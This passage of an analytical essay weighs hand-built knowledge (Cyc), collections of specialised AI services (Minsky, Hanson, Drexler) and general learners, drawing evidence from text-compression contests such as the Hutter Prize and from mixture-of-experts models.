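Lenat's prediction is hard to test because the threshold moved each time the project reached it. His defenders can point out that Cyc never got to 100 million assertions, so the prediction might still be right. But the theory also implies that as Cyc approached the threshold, each assertion should have made the next one cheaper and growth should have sped up sharply. Yuxi Liu's reconstruction shows the number of assertions doubling about every six years. The cost per assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to about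 70 cents after 2015, but many of the later assertions probably came from commercial projects with business rules that were already written down. Ordinary improvement with practice could also account for a sevenfold saving over three decades.

Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported on work with the Cleveland Clinic, where a doctor seeking candidates for a clinical study could type a request, such as one for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation. The system would return suitable candidates and explain why it chose each one.

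The clinic project also offers some evidence that knowledge entered for one purpose can help with another. Lenat said in 2019 that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's queries were already in the knowledge base. The project still needed about 120,000 new assertions, which at eight minutes each comes to 16,000 hours, or eight person-years, for one specialised application. Even if reuse saved a lot of work compared with starting from nothing, Cyc could still have cost more than an ordinary database with some medical vocabulary added. Former employees have raised that possibility about several of the company's projects.

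Outsiders had little chance to check what Cyc could do. Some organisations had tested it privately, but in 2015 Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who are sympathetic to reasoning with explicit knowledge, observed that nobody had published a systematic evaluation. In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, credits it with ideas about reasoning at scale, representing context and organising hierarchies that later spread through the industry. That claim is fair, but spreading useful techniques is very different from reaching general intelligence.

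### Why the takeoff did not come

Expert knowledge is hard to extract because specialists seldom think in rules. MYCIN's developers got around this by meeting repeatedly with two physicians and showing them how the program now behaved with the rules they had supplied at the previous meeting. The physicians could then spot a bad recommendation and work back to the missing condition. This method works when a specialist can recognise a wrong answer and there are few possible answers. Common sense has no equivalent set of test cases, and people have mostly never put it into words. Botanists on Cyc's staff struggled to state what they knew in CycL and sometimes had to ask Lenat to settle their disagreements.

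Having programs learn by reading was supposed to remove this labor, but it ran into a circular problem. "The ink is in the pen" and "the sheep is in the pen" have the same grammar. A program needs to know the sizes of pens and sheep to choose the right meaning, so it needs common sense to read the books that were meant to supply it. Lenat expected hand-entered knowledge to break the circle. The 2006 figure shows that this was still far off. If half of the translated sentences are wrong, a person has to check every one, because adding the wrong ones to the knowledge base would make later reading worse. People were still checking each new assertion by hand in 2023.

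The rules also interacted in ways their authors hadn't foreseen. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag would still be a statue. It had a true assertion that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, but nothing to prevent it from extending this to the statue. Nobody had thought to write that limit because no person would need it. Adding the limit for bronze statues corrects this error, but the system could still make the same mistake about an ice sculpture or a chocolate rabbit unless the author thinks of the right general rule.

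Such errors become harder to prevent as a knowledge base grows. Two hundred rules form about 20,000 pairs, which a determined team could check. Thirty million assertions form about 450 trillion pairs. Most of these pairs are unrelated, and microtheories keep many assertions apart, but someone has to decide where the boundaries go. Assertions can combine to produce nonsense if the boundaries are too loose, while boundaries that are too tight prevent the system from using its medical assertions to answer a question about insurance.

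So the wider system was still brittle, but in a different way. MYCIN failed outside its small subject, and its users could see where that subject ended. Cyc covered far more subjects but had gaps in all of them, and its users had less idea where those gaps were. These difficulties are strong evidence against entering general knowledge by hand, but weaker evidence against explicit knowledge as such. Cyc was a single, secretive project that stuck to one design philosophy for forty years, and other ways of filling a knowledge base might do better.

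### The case for keeping explicit knowledge

Lenat's last paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), argues that language models produce plausible answers that may be wrong, and sets out 16 requirements for trustworthy AI. A system that reasons from explicit knowledge can show every step of an argument and the source of every assertion in it, so a reader who doubts the answer knows exactly what to check.

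This extends MYCIN's WHY and HOW to much longer chains of reasoning, which is clearly useful for decisions such as how to treat a patient. Lenat and Marcus also say that even long arguments produced this way can be trustworthy, but that depends on the quality of the assertions. If each assertion is right 99.9 percent of the time, and errors are independent, an argument that uses 100 of them has all its premises right only about 90 percent of the time. Being able to audit the argument is a great help in finding the bad premise, but someone still has to do the audit.

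In the paper, Lenat and Marcus mainly recommend combining the two approaches, with a language model handling ordinary English and a system like Cyc checking the reasoning. They conceded that ChatGPT and Google's Bard were often better than Cyc at understanding English, a problem that had held Cyc up for decades. Lenat had always maintained that a program needed a large store of common sense entered by hand to understand English, but networks trained mainly to predict text had got further without one.

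A hybrid could still work well. The language model would translate documents into assertions, Cyc would reject those that contradicted its knowledge base, and people would review only the doubtful cases. However, Cyc could miss a false statement about a new subject, since the knowledge base may contain nothing that contradicts it. If people must still check most of what the model writes, the system keeps Cyc's reliability but also much of its cost.

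## The argument that general intelligence is a large collection of specialised abilities

The case for a collection of specialised abilities survives Cyc's record, because developers can also train abilities, buy them or have other programs build them. It has four premises:

1. Most useful competence is specific to a domain.
2. For a given amount of effort, a specialised system does better in its own domain than a general one.
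3. Developers can add abilities one at a time and join them through shared interfaces.
4. A collection that covers enough domains is generally intelligent.

Marvin Minsky, Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler each defended a version of this argument. Minsky's version was a theory of the human mind, Hanson's a forecast of how AI would progress, and Drexler's partly a description of AI products that already existed.

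### From a block-building robot to AI services

In the late 1960s Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students at MIT built a robot with cameras and a mechanical hand that copied structures made of children's blocks. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces Minsky's theory to this project. The project took several years and hundreds of small programs, with names like Move, See and Grasp. The robot could rarely work out an object's shape by vision alone, so it also needed knowledge of which objects were likely to be there. Minsky and Papert concluded that no single method was enough even for stacking blocks.

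Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* extends this conclusion to people. It describes a mind as made of "agents", processes simple enough to understand, which combine into larger "agencies". No agent is intelligent by itself. In the section *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, Minsky wrote of intelligence that "the trick is that there is no trick". He argued that people have many imperfect methods and switch to another when one fails. The robot is weak evidence for such a broad theory, since it shows only that the methods of the 1960s worked badly on their own. Singh noted in 2003 that few people had tried to implement much of the theory.

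Hanson's version comes from a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected a single AI system to improve itself very quickly and leave all others behind. Hanson distinguished between a system's architecture, which is its most important and least modular features, and its content, which is its small, modular features. If progress comes mostly from content, developers with common standards can build on each other's work, and no single project is likely to get far ahead of the others.

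Hanson's example was Cyc. He argued that if Lenat was even roughly right about the importance of knowledge, serious later projects would import Cyc's knowledge, whatever they thought of its design. In 2010 he compared minds to cities. By one estimate the land around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because of how the city is organised, yet nobody has a theory for designing a vastly better city from scratch. Cities work because people got many details right, and Hanson thought the same was true of minds. The comparison illustrates his view but does little to support it, because whether minds resemble cities in this way is the point in dispute.

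*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) restated the argument for the age of machine learning. Under what Drexler calls Comprehensive AI Services, general capability comes from many bounded services, such as translation, image recognition and engineering design. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new ones. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service is a tile covering part of that space, and the gaps are tasks that no service can yet do. A large company works somewhat like this. Its chemists, accountants and engineers trained separately and at the same time, and together they do things none of them could do alone.

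### How much competence is specific to a domain

The case for building a separate system for each occupation depends on how much of the knowledge each one requires is specific to it. Suppose each of 100 occupations requires 100 units of knowledge, of which 80 are specific to the occupation and 20 are common to all of them. Separate systems would have to learn 10,000 units in total, while systems that shared the common part would have to learn 8,020, only about a fifth less. If instead 20 units were specific and 80 common, sharing would reduce the total to 2,080.

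DENDRAL and MYCIN are evidence that the collection of specialised abilities is large, at least in expert work. Drexler adds that subjects such as organic chemistry and financial management depend little on each other, so separate systems can learn them in parallel.

But one of Drexler's own examples counts against this argument. Translation is a bounded task, yet Drexler expects a translator to improve with deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. If a translator, a legal adviser and a medical assistant all need much of the same knowledge, learning it once takes less work than learning it three times. Drexler can accept this, because services can share components, but the shared component would then look a lot like a general predictor.

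Yudkowsky made a more basic objection by comparing a human skill to a toaster, the final product of a whole economy. An economy that can make toasters has metalworking, wiring and transport, so it can make dishwashers too. Similarly, a system that did biology research as people do would have to form hypotheses, make long-range plans and handle abstractions, and with those abilities it could learn many other jobs. Yudkowsky allowed an exception for tasks that can be done by an inhuman shortcut, as Deep Blue did with chess.

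Language models fit this prediction fairly well, since the same model can write programs, translate and answer medical questions. This weakens the idea that human-level competence in narrow fields must come first, though it doesn't prove that a narrow system could never do biology research.

Minsky gave a reason to expect specialised systems to do better for the same effort. He imagined a gene for a substance that has one function in the heart and another in the brain. Any change that improves one function will probably harm the other, so both stop improving. Gene duplication solves this problem because each copy can then adapt to one organ. In *ONR Final Report 1988*, written for the US Office of Naval Research, Minsky (1988) applied the same reasoning to neural networks. He expected that if a single, highly connected network learned several very different tasks, they would interfere with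 each other more as the network grew. He added that enthusiasts would disagree and that the question could only be settled in the future.

The prediction has failed in that form. Networks far larger than any that existed in 1988 do very different tasks with the same weights, and larger ones have generally done better. Some of them do separate tasks internally, however, which Minsky might have welcomed. Drexler describes a translation network in which a managing component sends each sentence fragment to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. This design can increase a model's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little extra computation. The experts all start with the same design and specialise during training without anyone assigning them subjects, so specialisation can be efficient even when nobody builds the specialists separately.

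### The cost of joining systems

A hundred systems form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If an engineer needed a week to connect each pair, the work would take about 95 years, and adding another system would require 100 more connections. With a common language, each system needs only one interface, so 100 are enough, and a new system adds one more.

But the common language must be able to express everything the systems send each other. Suppose each of the 100 systems eventually needs to send one kind of information that the language's designers didn't foresee, and half the other systems need to use it. The designers then have to extend the language 100 times and revise about 50 interfaces each time. That makes about 5,000 revisions, slightly more than the number of pairs of systems. A language that could express everything from the start would avoid this work, but Cyc's staff spent decades trying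 to build one.

Systems that learn for themselves are even harder to combine. Yudkowsky described two AI systems seeing an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it. Even if both run the same source code, they need a specially designed language to exchange what they have learned. He observed in 2008 that developers could get databases of raw examples but not ready-made learned content, so each new program did its own learning. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many incompatible forms and then converge on standards, especially once there are commercial products.

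Hanson turned out to be partly right about trade in learned content. Developers now download the weights of an open model such as Qwen3 and train it further. But they usually start from one whole model, which avoids the harder problem of combining what two different models have learned.

Minsky thought that most pairs of systems would never need a connection, and he conjectured that the number of connections each part needs would level off as a system grew. If 100 systems form ten groups of ten, there are 45 pairs within each group, or 450 in all. Giving each group a manager adds 45 pairs among the managers, for a total of 495, a tenth of the 4,950 pairs without groups. But managers work from summaries, so if a summary omits a detail, no other group can use it.

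In the section *In-Sight*, Minsky wrote that the brain's many specialised organs almost certainly "share no common language code". The section *Internal Communication* explains why translation between small agents is harder than translation between human languages. An English word has several meanings, so a translator can look for one that the other language shares, but an agent that does only one thing may have nothing in common with its neighbour. Minsky's example in *Communication Among Agents* is an agent called Get, which is too specialised to understand a request for an apple.

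His solution was for agencies to use each other's effects without understanding how the other agency produces them. Singh describes one such mechanism, in which a single signal for "apple" reaches many agencies and each responds in its own way. The colour agency might switch to red and the shape agency to round. Nobody has to define a grammar, but every agency has to learn its own response to the signal, which makes it harder to add abilities one at a time. Evolution and childhood have adjusted the parts of a brain to one another, but components from separate suppliers haven't been through that adjustment.

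Drexler proposes learning the common language by training the components together. A network turns each request and each service into a vector, a list of numbers, and the system chooses the services whose vectors are closest to the request's. Drexler cites a search method that finds 100 near neighbours among more than 10 million vectors in milliseconds. However, the network that encodes the requests must interpret an unfamiliar one well enough to place it near the right service, so the narrow services depend on a component that can interpret a broad range of tasks. Teams of AI agents can instead use ordinary English as the common language, because each agent is already a general language model.

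### Tasks that no service covers

A collection of specialised services can cover most requests and still be unable to complete most jobs. Suppose there are a million kinds of task, and the second most common comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. A thousand services, one for each of the most common kinds, would cover 52 percent of requests. Ten thousand would cover 68 percent and a hundred thousand 84 percent. If each job consisted of 20 independent requests, the largest of these collections could complete only about 3 percent of jobs. The tasks in a real job are related, so the true figure would probably be higher.

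Tasks that need more than one domain are a further problem. A hundred domains form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, far too many for developers to build a service for each. But many of these tasks can be divided among specialists. The manager of a chemical plant, for example, needs to know only a little of what the chemists and accountants know.

Splitting a task is less reliable when one specialist doesn't know what matters to another. Suppose an airline pilot needs an antibiotic. A medical service might choose a drug that occasionally causes mild dizziness and leave the dizziness out of its summary because it doesn't matter for most patients. An aviation service that knows the rules for pilots would have no reason to object. A developer could add a question about dizziness to the interface, but only after somebody had thought of the problem.

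Drexler proposes filling these gaps with a service that builds new services. Suppose farmers want to identify a new wheat disease from photographs. The development service would interpret the request, prompt the farmers for labelled pictures, choose a network design, then train and test the network. The first diagnosis might take days, but later ones would take seconds. Drexler describes such a service as a backstop for tasks that existing services don't cover. AI research systems that can search for new architectures and training algorithms form a second backstop, which is broader but uses more resources.

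This closes the gaps only if the development service can cope with tasks unlike those its builders prepared it for. But a system that can do that is a general learner, which Drexler doesn't deny. The slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019) include the line "Automated service development is general intelligence". Drexler expects the development service to delegate to narrower services, such as one that chooses algorithms, but some part of the system still has to work out what an unfamiliar task requires.

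So the fourth premise is true of an open-ended world only if the collection includes a general learner. Drexler's proposal is therefore a way of using general learning, not an alternative to it, but it is still a useful way to organise AI. The general learning can happen during development, while users get stable products that developers have tested for particular tasks, and no single agent has to control everything.

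Building a service also makes most sense when a task will come up again. The pilot's question may arise only once, with no past examples to train on, and building a service for it would take far more work than answering it. A person would answer it by combining what they already know about drugs and flying.

### Whether general intelligence is "compact"

*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, compares two hypotheses. Under the compact hypothesis, a single method, not built from many narrow ones, works efficiently on most real-world problems, so getting better at prediction in one domain reliably helps in others. Under the ensemble hypothesis, general intelligence selects, generates and combines many narrow methods, and progress in one domain often doesn't transfer.

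The essay tentatively favours the ensemble hypothesis, mainly because of evidence from the brain. Damage to one brain region can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and a much rarer condition has the opposite effect. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The essay takes these facts as evidence against a fully general method of perception.

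These findings are better evidence about what the brain has learned than about how it learns. The change between six and nine months could come from a general learning process adapting to the faces a baby sees. The essay itself notes that in people born blind, the brain's visual area can take on other work, such as reading braille. One learning process could therefore produce many specialised circuits.

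A comment on the essay distinguishes systems with a fixed set of specialised processes from systems that can create a new process for a new task. The author replied that the ensemble hypothesis was mainly about the second kind. Interpreted that way, the hypothesis comes close to describing a general learner that produces narrow skills, much like Drexler's service that builds services. It then differs from the compact hypothesis mostly on how far improving one skill helps the others.

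The essay doesn't use "compact" to mean short, either. It counts AIXI as an ensemble because AIXI combines so many programs, even though its definition is short. Legg's 2006 theorem is about how long a powerful predictor must be, so it doesn't settle whether the predictor consists of separate parts.

Yudkowsky compared humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. That would be surprising if each of the many abilities that people have and chimpanzees lack needed its own additional machinery. A defender of the collection view can reply that people also inherit a huge stock of language and methods from earlier generations, which Minsky included among the sources of human resourcefulness. The two explanations are compatible, since a fairly small improvement in the learner could let it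 absorb far more of what others know.

### Content and algorithms in language models

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as knowledge. Yudkowsky called nearly everything in Cyc "fake knowledge". He proposed testing a system by replacing every English name in it with a random string and seeing what it can still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but he thought Cyc would be left with little beyond some simple mathematics. Hanson replied that the same replacement would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation.

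Hanson's reply seems right. If a developer consistently replaced each token in the training data with a different one, a language model could learn to predict the data just as well, but nobody could read its answers. Cyc is still open to Yudkowsky's other complaint, that it lacked abilities such as sensing, acting and reasoning with probabilities.

Hanson's "content" also included anything within an architecture that helps a system focus its attention well, as well as facts such as the capital of France. He thought an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows. Language models inherit much of it from text, but developers build them by feeding data into a general learning architecture, and Hanson had called the hope of reaching human-level intelligence that way "pure fantasy". Yudkowsky did no better on this point, since he rejected neural networks in 2008 and argued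 that developers needed to understand intelligence before they could build it.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much training recipes and training data each contributed to later progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text, then trained models on different combinations of the two. Comparing prediction losses would have been misleading because the training data varied, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

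Better data gave a 12.0-fold gain in efficiency, so a model could reach the same score with about a twelfth of the computation. Better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two kinds of improvement were nearly independent, and adding their effects explained 88 percent of the variation in scores.

In one respect, this supports the case for content. Better text helped old training recipes as well as new ones, so its value carried over from one design to another, much as Hanson had hoped Cyc's knowledge would. But the recipes shared raw text, and each model had to learn from it again, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 description of how AI developers shared content.

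The result gives little support to the argument for a collection of specialised systems. Every model in the study was a general predictor, and the better data was mostly a larger and better-filtered sample of the web. In 2019 the text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 developers were using trained classifiers to choose the pages most likely to improve a model, so some of the gain credited to data came from better algorithms for choosing it. The study also starts with the GPT-2 recipe, so it doesn't measure the value of the earlier discoveries that made GPT-2 possible.

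The largest training runs used 10^19 arithmetic operations, which a machine performing 10^15 a second could finish in under three hours. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which can also learn from lower-quality text. They add that much of the work on model design went into making very large training runs possible. Their experiment misses most of that benefit because it compares models at the same small scale. The 12.0 and 3.7 therefore can't be used to divide the credit for today's largest models.

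## Combining specialised compressors into a general one

Narrow systems are hard to combine when their outputs have no common format. Predictors all output a probability for the next symbol, whatever their subject, so an engineer can write separate predictors for text, speech and images and let a learning rule combine them. This approach falls between the two routes because the goal is still prediction, but people supply knowledge of each kind of data.

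### The compression rate method

Burfoot blamed the slow progress of AI research on the way researchers tested their ideas. He cited the biophysicist John Platt, who argued in 1964 that particle physics advanced quickly because physicists could test theories and drop the bad ones. In Platt's example, physicists thought of an experiment at supper, had the apparatus ready by midnight and detected the predicted pulses by four in the morning. Computer vision had no comparable way to decide which of two theories of images was better.

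Burfoot replaced the experiment with a large, fixed database, such as a collection of speech recordings. Anyone with a theory of the data builds it into a lossless compressor, and the score is the size of the compressed database plus the length of the compressor. Nobody has to judge the result, because the decoder either reproduces the database exactly or doesn't.

When the compressor's own size is counted, a theory improves the total only if it saves more bits than it takes to write. A grammatical rule that takes 2,000 bits to write and saves one bit in every 10,000 words makes up for its length only after 20 million words, so a large database can justify a much more detailed theory than a small one. Counting the compressor also penalises what Burfoot called the pure experimental approach, in which an engineer uses an enormous almanac to look up the recorded bridge most like the one in question.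 Storing such an almanac in the compressor would add about as many bits as it saved.

One of Burfoot's examples was a camera beside a highway. To compress years of its video well, a researcher would eventually need theories of windshields, hubcaps and number plates. Critics replied that pixels are too noisy for such knowledge to matter. Suppose a general image compressor needs 4 million bits for a frame, of which 3 million encode random sensor noise and 200,000 encode ten cars, at 20,000 bits each. A model of cars that cut this to 2,000 bits each would save 180,000 bits, or 4.5 percent of the frame. That is enough to win a contest, but it is a small gain for modelling everything in the picture that a person would care about.

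Another critic pointed out that JPEG earns no credit under this method, even though it makes photographs about 90 percent smaller by discarding detail that people hardly notice. A researcher can make any lossy method lossless by adding a list of corrections, but the corrections would be mostly noise. The lossless score is therefore objective but counts a great deal that has nothing to do with understanding.

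### The dispute with Tyler

In the 2011 discussion, Burfoot contrasted this programme with the one he attributed to Hutter, Legg and Tyler, which treated text compression as a problem of mathematics and algorithm design. Under that approach, researchers would find a general compressor, test it on simple problems and then apply it to text without studying text. Burfoot instead wanted researchers to study grammar, parsing and the structure of words. He expected a good compressor to fail on data it wasn't designed for. He thought progress would come from better scores on existing databases and from new, broader databases.

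Tyler thought this description was partly wrong. Burfoot had written that the general approach needs only one fact about the world, that it is computable. Tyler answered that it needs Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Tyler was right about this, because any finite record has endlessly many computable continuations, and computability alone gives no reason to expect one over another.

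Tyler's main reply was that a general-purpose system could build whatever narrow systems people needed, in which case decades of work on theories of hubcaps might be wasted. This is compatible with Burfoot's claim that general compressors were out of reach "at this stage", since a system has to exist before it can build anything. Burfoot's position was the more practical one in 2011, but Tyler's looks better now that language models write software and even compress images and audio.

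Results from competitive text compression offer a way to check Burfoot's advice. Programmers had been competing under rules very like his since 2006, and the winners had mostly built specialised compressors.

### How a context-mixing compressor works

The PAQ family of compressors, which Mahoney began, predicts a file one bit at a time. Each program contains many small models, and each model keeps statistics on what has followed a particular kind of context. One model may use the last three characters as its context, and another the current word. A model for images may use the pixel above, and a model for tables the cell above. The later program cmix also detects whether the data is text, an image or executable code, and transforms it accordingly.

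A component called the mixer combines the models' probabilities that the next bit is a 1. It first converts each probability p into log-odds, s = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero for an even chance, positive if a 1 is more likely and negative if a 0 is. It then multiplies each s by that model's weight, adds the results to get a total S, and converts S back into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−S)).

Suppose three models are predicting a bit in a Wikipedia article:

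| Model | Probability of a 1 | Log-odds | Weight | Weight × log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three characters | 0.7 | 0.847 | 0.30 | 0.254 |
| Current word | 0.9 | 2.197 | 0.60 | 1.318 |
| Table column | 0.4 | −0.405 | 0.20 | −0.081 |

The total is 1.491, which corresponds to a probability of 0.816. If the bit is a 1, the arithmetic coder uses 0.29 bits for it. The mixer then adjusts the weights. It subtracts its own probability from the actual bit, which gives an error of 1 − 0.816 = 0.184, and adds to each weight

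learning rate × error × that model's log-odds.

With a learning rate of 0.1 (large, to make the change visible), the weights become 0.316, 0.640 and 0.193. The word model's weight rises most because its prediction was the strongest and was correct. The table model's weight falls slightly because its prediction favoured the wrong bit. Combining the same three predictions with the new weights would give a probability of 0.832 for a 1. If the bit had been a 0, encoding it would have taken 2.44 bits, and the weights would have become 0.231, 0.421 and 0.233.

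The adjustment is a small step in the direction that most reduces the code length of the bit just coded, so the mixer is a very small neural network trained on its own prediction loss. The decoder repeats each adjustment, as in a prequential code, so the compressed file doesn't need to contain any weights.

This mixing differs from the averaging that guarantees a code at most log₂ K bits longer than the code from the best of K predictors. An average of probabilities can never exceed the highest of them. If two models each give a probability of 0.9 based on independent evidence, a mixer with weights of 1 gives 0.988. If their evidence overlaps, the mixer learns lower weights. In MYCIN, the people writing the rules had to notice such overlaps themselves.

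A PAQ-style program can also keep several sets of weights and choose among them by context, so that the table model gets a large weight inside a table and a small one in prose. In cmix, a final stage adjusts the mixed probability using the results of earlier predictions. For example, if bits given a 0.9 probability of being 1 were 1 only 85 percent of the time, it lowers the probability.

### The Hutter Prize

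Mahoney opened a public ranking of text compressors in May 2006 to encourage research on modelling language, which includes telling a likely phrase such as "recognize speech" from an unlikely one such as "reckon eyes peach" (*Large Text Compression Benchmark*). Programs compress the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia, and the size of the decompressor counts towards the score. *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) sets no limit on time or memory.

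The Hutter Prize, funded by Marcus Hutter, followed in August 2006 with much tighter rules. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, it is meant to encourage intelligent compressors as a path to artificial general intelligence. The prize used the first 100 million bytes of the file until 2020 and has used the full billion since.

Under the Hutter Prize rules, a program may use up to 10 gigabytes of memory but no graphics processor. It has about 49 hours on one core of the test laptop, or 22 millionths of a second for each of the file's 8 billion bits. The total size includes the compressor and the self-extracting archive. An entrant must reduce the record by at least 1 percent, which earns €5,000, and larger improvements earn proportionally more.

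By the end of October 2026 the record was 100,424,672 bytes, about a tenth of the original size. Vladimir Ivanov set it on 24 July 2026 with a program called fx2-cmix-T and won €37,300. His entry came five days after the previous winning entry and improved the record by 7.5 percent, while most winners since 2020 had improved it by 1.0 to 1.6 percent. It saved almost as many bytes as all the previous winners since 2020 combined.

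The earlier winners show where the smaller gains came from. Kaido Orav's fx-cmix, from February 2024, divided most of its contexts among 30 main predictors and added contexts for brackets, quotations, table columns, links and Wikipedia templates. That September, Orav and Byron Knoll's fx2-cmix added some natural language processing and new transformations for dictionary words and Wikipedia markup, and improved the order of the articles. Placing similar articles near each other means that the models have recently processed the relevant words. *Begin 30 Day Comment Period On Kaido Orav's fx2-cmix* (Bowery, 2024) gives the sizes as 441,463 bytes for the program and 110,351,665 for the archive, so the hand-written part was 0.4 percent of the total.

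David Freelan's *cmix-obias*, which won on 19 July 2026, descends from the same programs. Fifteen optimisations made it 76 percent faster, and Freelan used the time saved to run an LSTM, a neural network that keeps a summary of the preceding text and updates it with each byte. Freelan also trained a small correcting network in advance, whose weights take up 23,002 bytes. Under these rules, making the specialised models faster leaves more time for general learning.

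### Why large language models cannot compete for it

Large language models such as Chinchilla 70B predict this file better than any prize winner, but their weights make them too big to enter. Even the smallest Qwen3 model's weights are six times the size of the whole winning entry. Shrinking the model makes its predictions worse. *ts_zip*, a compressor that uses a language model with 169 million parameters, reduces the file to 135,443,237 bytes, which is 35 percent larger than the record even before counting the weights. Including them at one byte per parameter would more than double that total.

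The limits on memory and time would exclude most of these models anyway. A model with 14 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and needs about 28 billion arithmetic operations per token. At 100 billion operations a second, a processor core would take more than two years to process the roughly 250 million tokens in the file.

In *Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll's fx2-cmix Wins 7950€ Hutter Prize Award!* (2024), James Bowery, one of the organisers, argues that restricting entries to one general-purpose processor rewards advances that apply generally, regardless of which methods suit the industry's current hardware. That is a reasonable aim for a prize, but 22 microseconds per bit allows many table lookups and very little neural computation, so the rule favours collections of small models. Their success in the contest is therefore weak evidence of what would work best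 in a data centre.

### Specialists against a single network

Mahoney's unrestricted ranking is a fairer comparison. In *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks*, Bellard (2019) observed that the best compressors used neural networks mostly to mix the statistics of many hand-coded models. Bellard's *NNCP* instead uses a neural network for all its predictions. The network learns from the file while compressing it, as PAQ's mixer does.

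In March 2026 Mahoney ranked NNCP first, about 1 percent ahead of cmix, but on the first 100 million bytes cmix's archive was 2 percent smaller. A plausible explanation is that hand-written models help most when data is scarce, and that a general learner overtakes them as it processes more. Two file sizes are weak evidence for such a trend, and the larger file contains the smaller one.

Tommy He (2026), in *tufazip*, took the general approach further. He first trained a small Transformer offline and compressed its weights into 4.33 million bytes. The compressor copies the small network's two trained layers to make a twelve-layer network with 163 million parameters, which continues to learn from the file. This reduced the total to 105,388,353 bytes. Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* that the compressor takes about a week to run on two Nvidia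 B200 data-centre graphics processors.

| Program | Total size in bytes | Method | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 322,630,796 | Repeated strings | Under 2 minutes |
| cmix v21 | 108,244,767 | Context mixing | 7 days |
| NNCP v3.2 | 107,261,318 | Transformer | 3 days |
| tufazip | 105,388,353 | Transformer | About a week, on two B200s |
| fx2-cmix-T | 100,424,672 | Hybrid | Within the prize's limit |

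(The times come from different machines, so they give only a rough idea of the cost.)

Downing adds that a dozen compressors, all hybrids, can beat tufazip. Ivanov's must be one of them, since its total is 5 million bytes lower. So on a gigabyte of text, combinations of methods have regained the lead over a single network, even one with far more computing power. This doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the hand-written models, because the hybrids also contain general learners.

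It is also unclear how much of the improvement concerns language. The Hutter Prize rules allow a program to work on this one file and fail on every other. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, asks whether the winners are learning syntax and meaning or only formatting, and suspects that recent entries, unlike the older PAQ8, are heavily overfitted to the file. Counting the program's length doesn't prevent this, since a short rule about Wikipedia's links can save a lot of space on Wikipedia but none on a novel. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026) tests general-purpose compressors with 8 gigabytes of memory. Testing general-purpose compressors is a better check on whether such gains carry over.

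Burfoot might not have minded the overfitting, since he wanted compressors to fit their data. The record supports a modest version of his view, that telling a learner where to look helps when data and computing power are both limited. Such guidance contributes much less than an expert system's rules do. A rule in MYCIN states a conclusion about bacteria, while a table model in a compressor specifies only that the cell above is worth consulting. The model gathers its statistics from the file, and the mixer learns how much weight to give its predictions.

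Adding a specialist is also easy here, unlike in Cyc. A programmer writes a new model that outputs a probability, and if the model is useless, the mixer learns to give it almost no weight. This works because all the models have the same task, and the mixer can compare their predictions with the actual bit each time. A medical service and an aviation service that have to agree on a pilot's prescription don't share a single task or get such immediate feedback.

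### Mixture-of-experts layers

Like the translation network that Drexler described, many large language models contain "mixture-of-experts" layers, which readers may confuse with both compressors and expert systems because of the name. In an ordinary Transformer layer, every token passes through the same block of weights. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such blocks, called experts, perhaps 64 of them, and a small network called a router. For each token, the router scores the blocks and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer scales the chosen blocks' outputs according to those scores, adds them up and passes the result to the next layer. If the router picks 2 blocks of 64, each token uses a thirty-second of the layer's expert weights.

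Expert blocks resemble the models in PAQ mostly in that a weighted sum combines their outputs. Each PAQ model makes a complete prediction that a programmer can test separately, and someone chose which information it uses. An expert block outputs a list of numbers that means nothing without the layers around it. The developer trains the blocks and the router together on the same prediction loss. A block may end up handling punctuation, or a mixture of things with no obvious name. Even a block that handles punctuation couldn't be removed and used as a punctuation program.

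These blocks contain no rules taken from specialists either. A developer who wants the model to know more medicine adds medical text to the training data, and training determines which weights change. Such a model is a general predictor that divides its computation among blocks to run more efficiently. The number of experts in its specification is not evidence that anyone built it from narrow systems.

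## General models against specialised systems on the same tasks

Compressing Wikipedia is a fairly easy test of a language model's generality, because language models learn from text. Compressing kinds of data the model has rarely seen is a harder test. In 2023, Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B, which DeepMind had trained mainly on text, to compress photographs and recorded speech. They compared it with PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and audio.

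### Text models as compressors of images and sound

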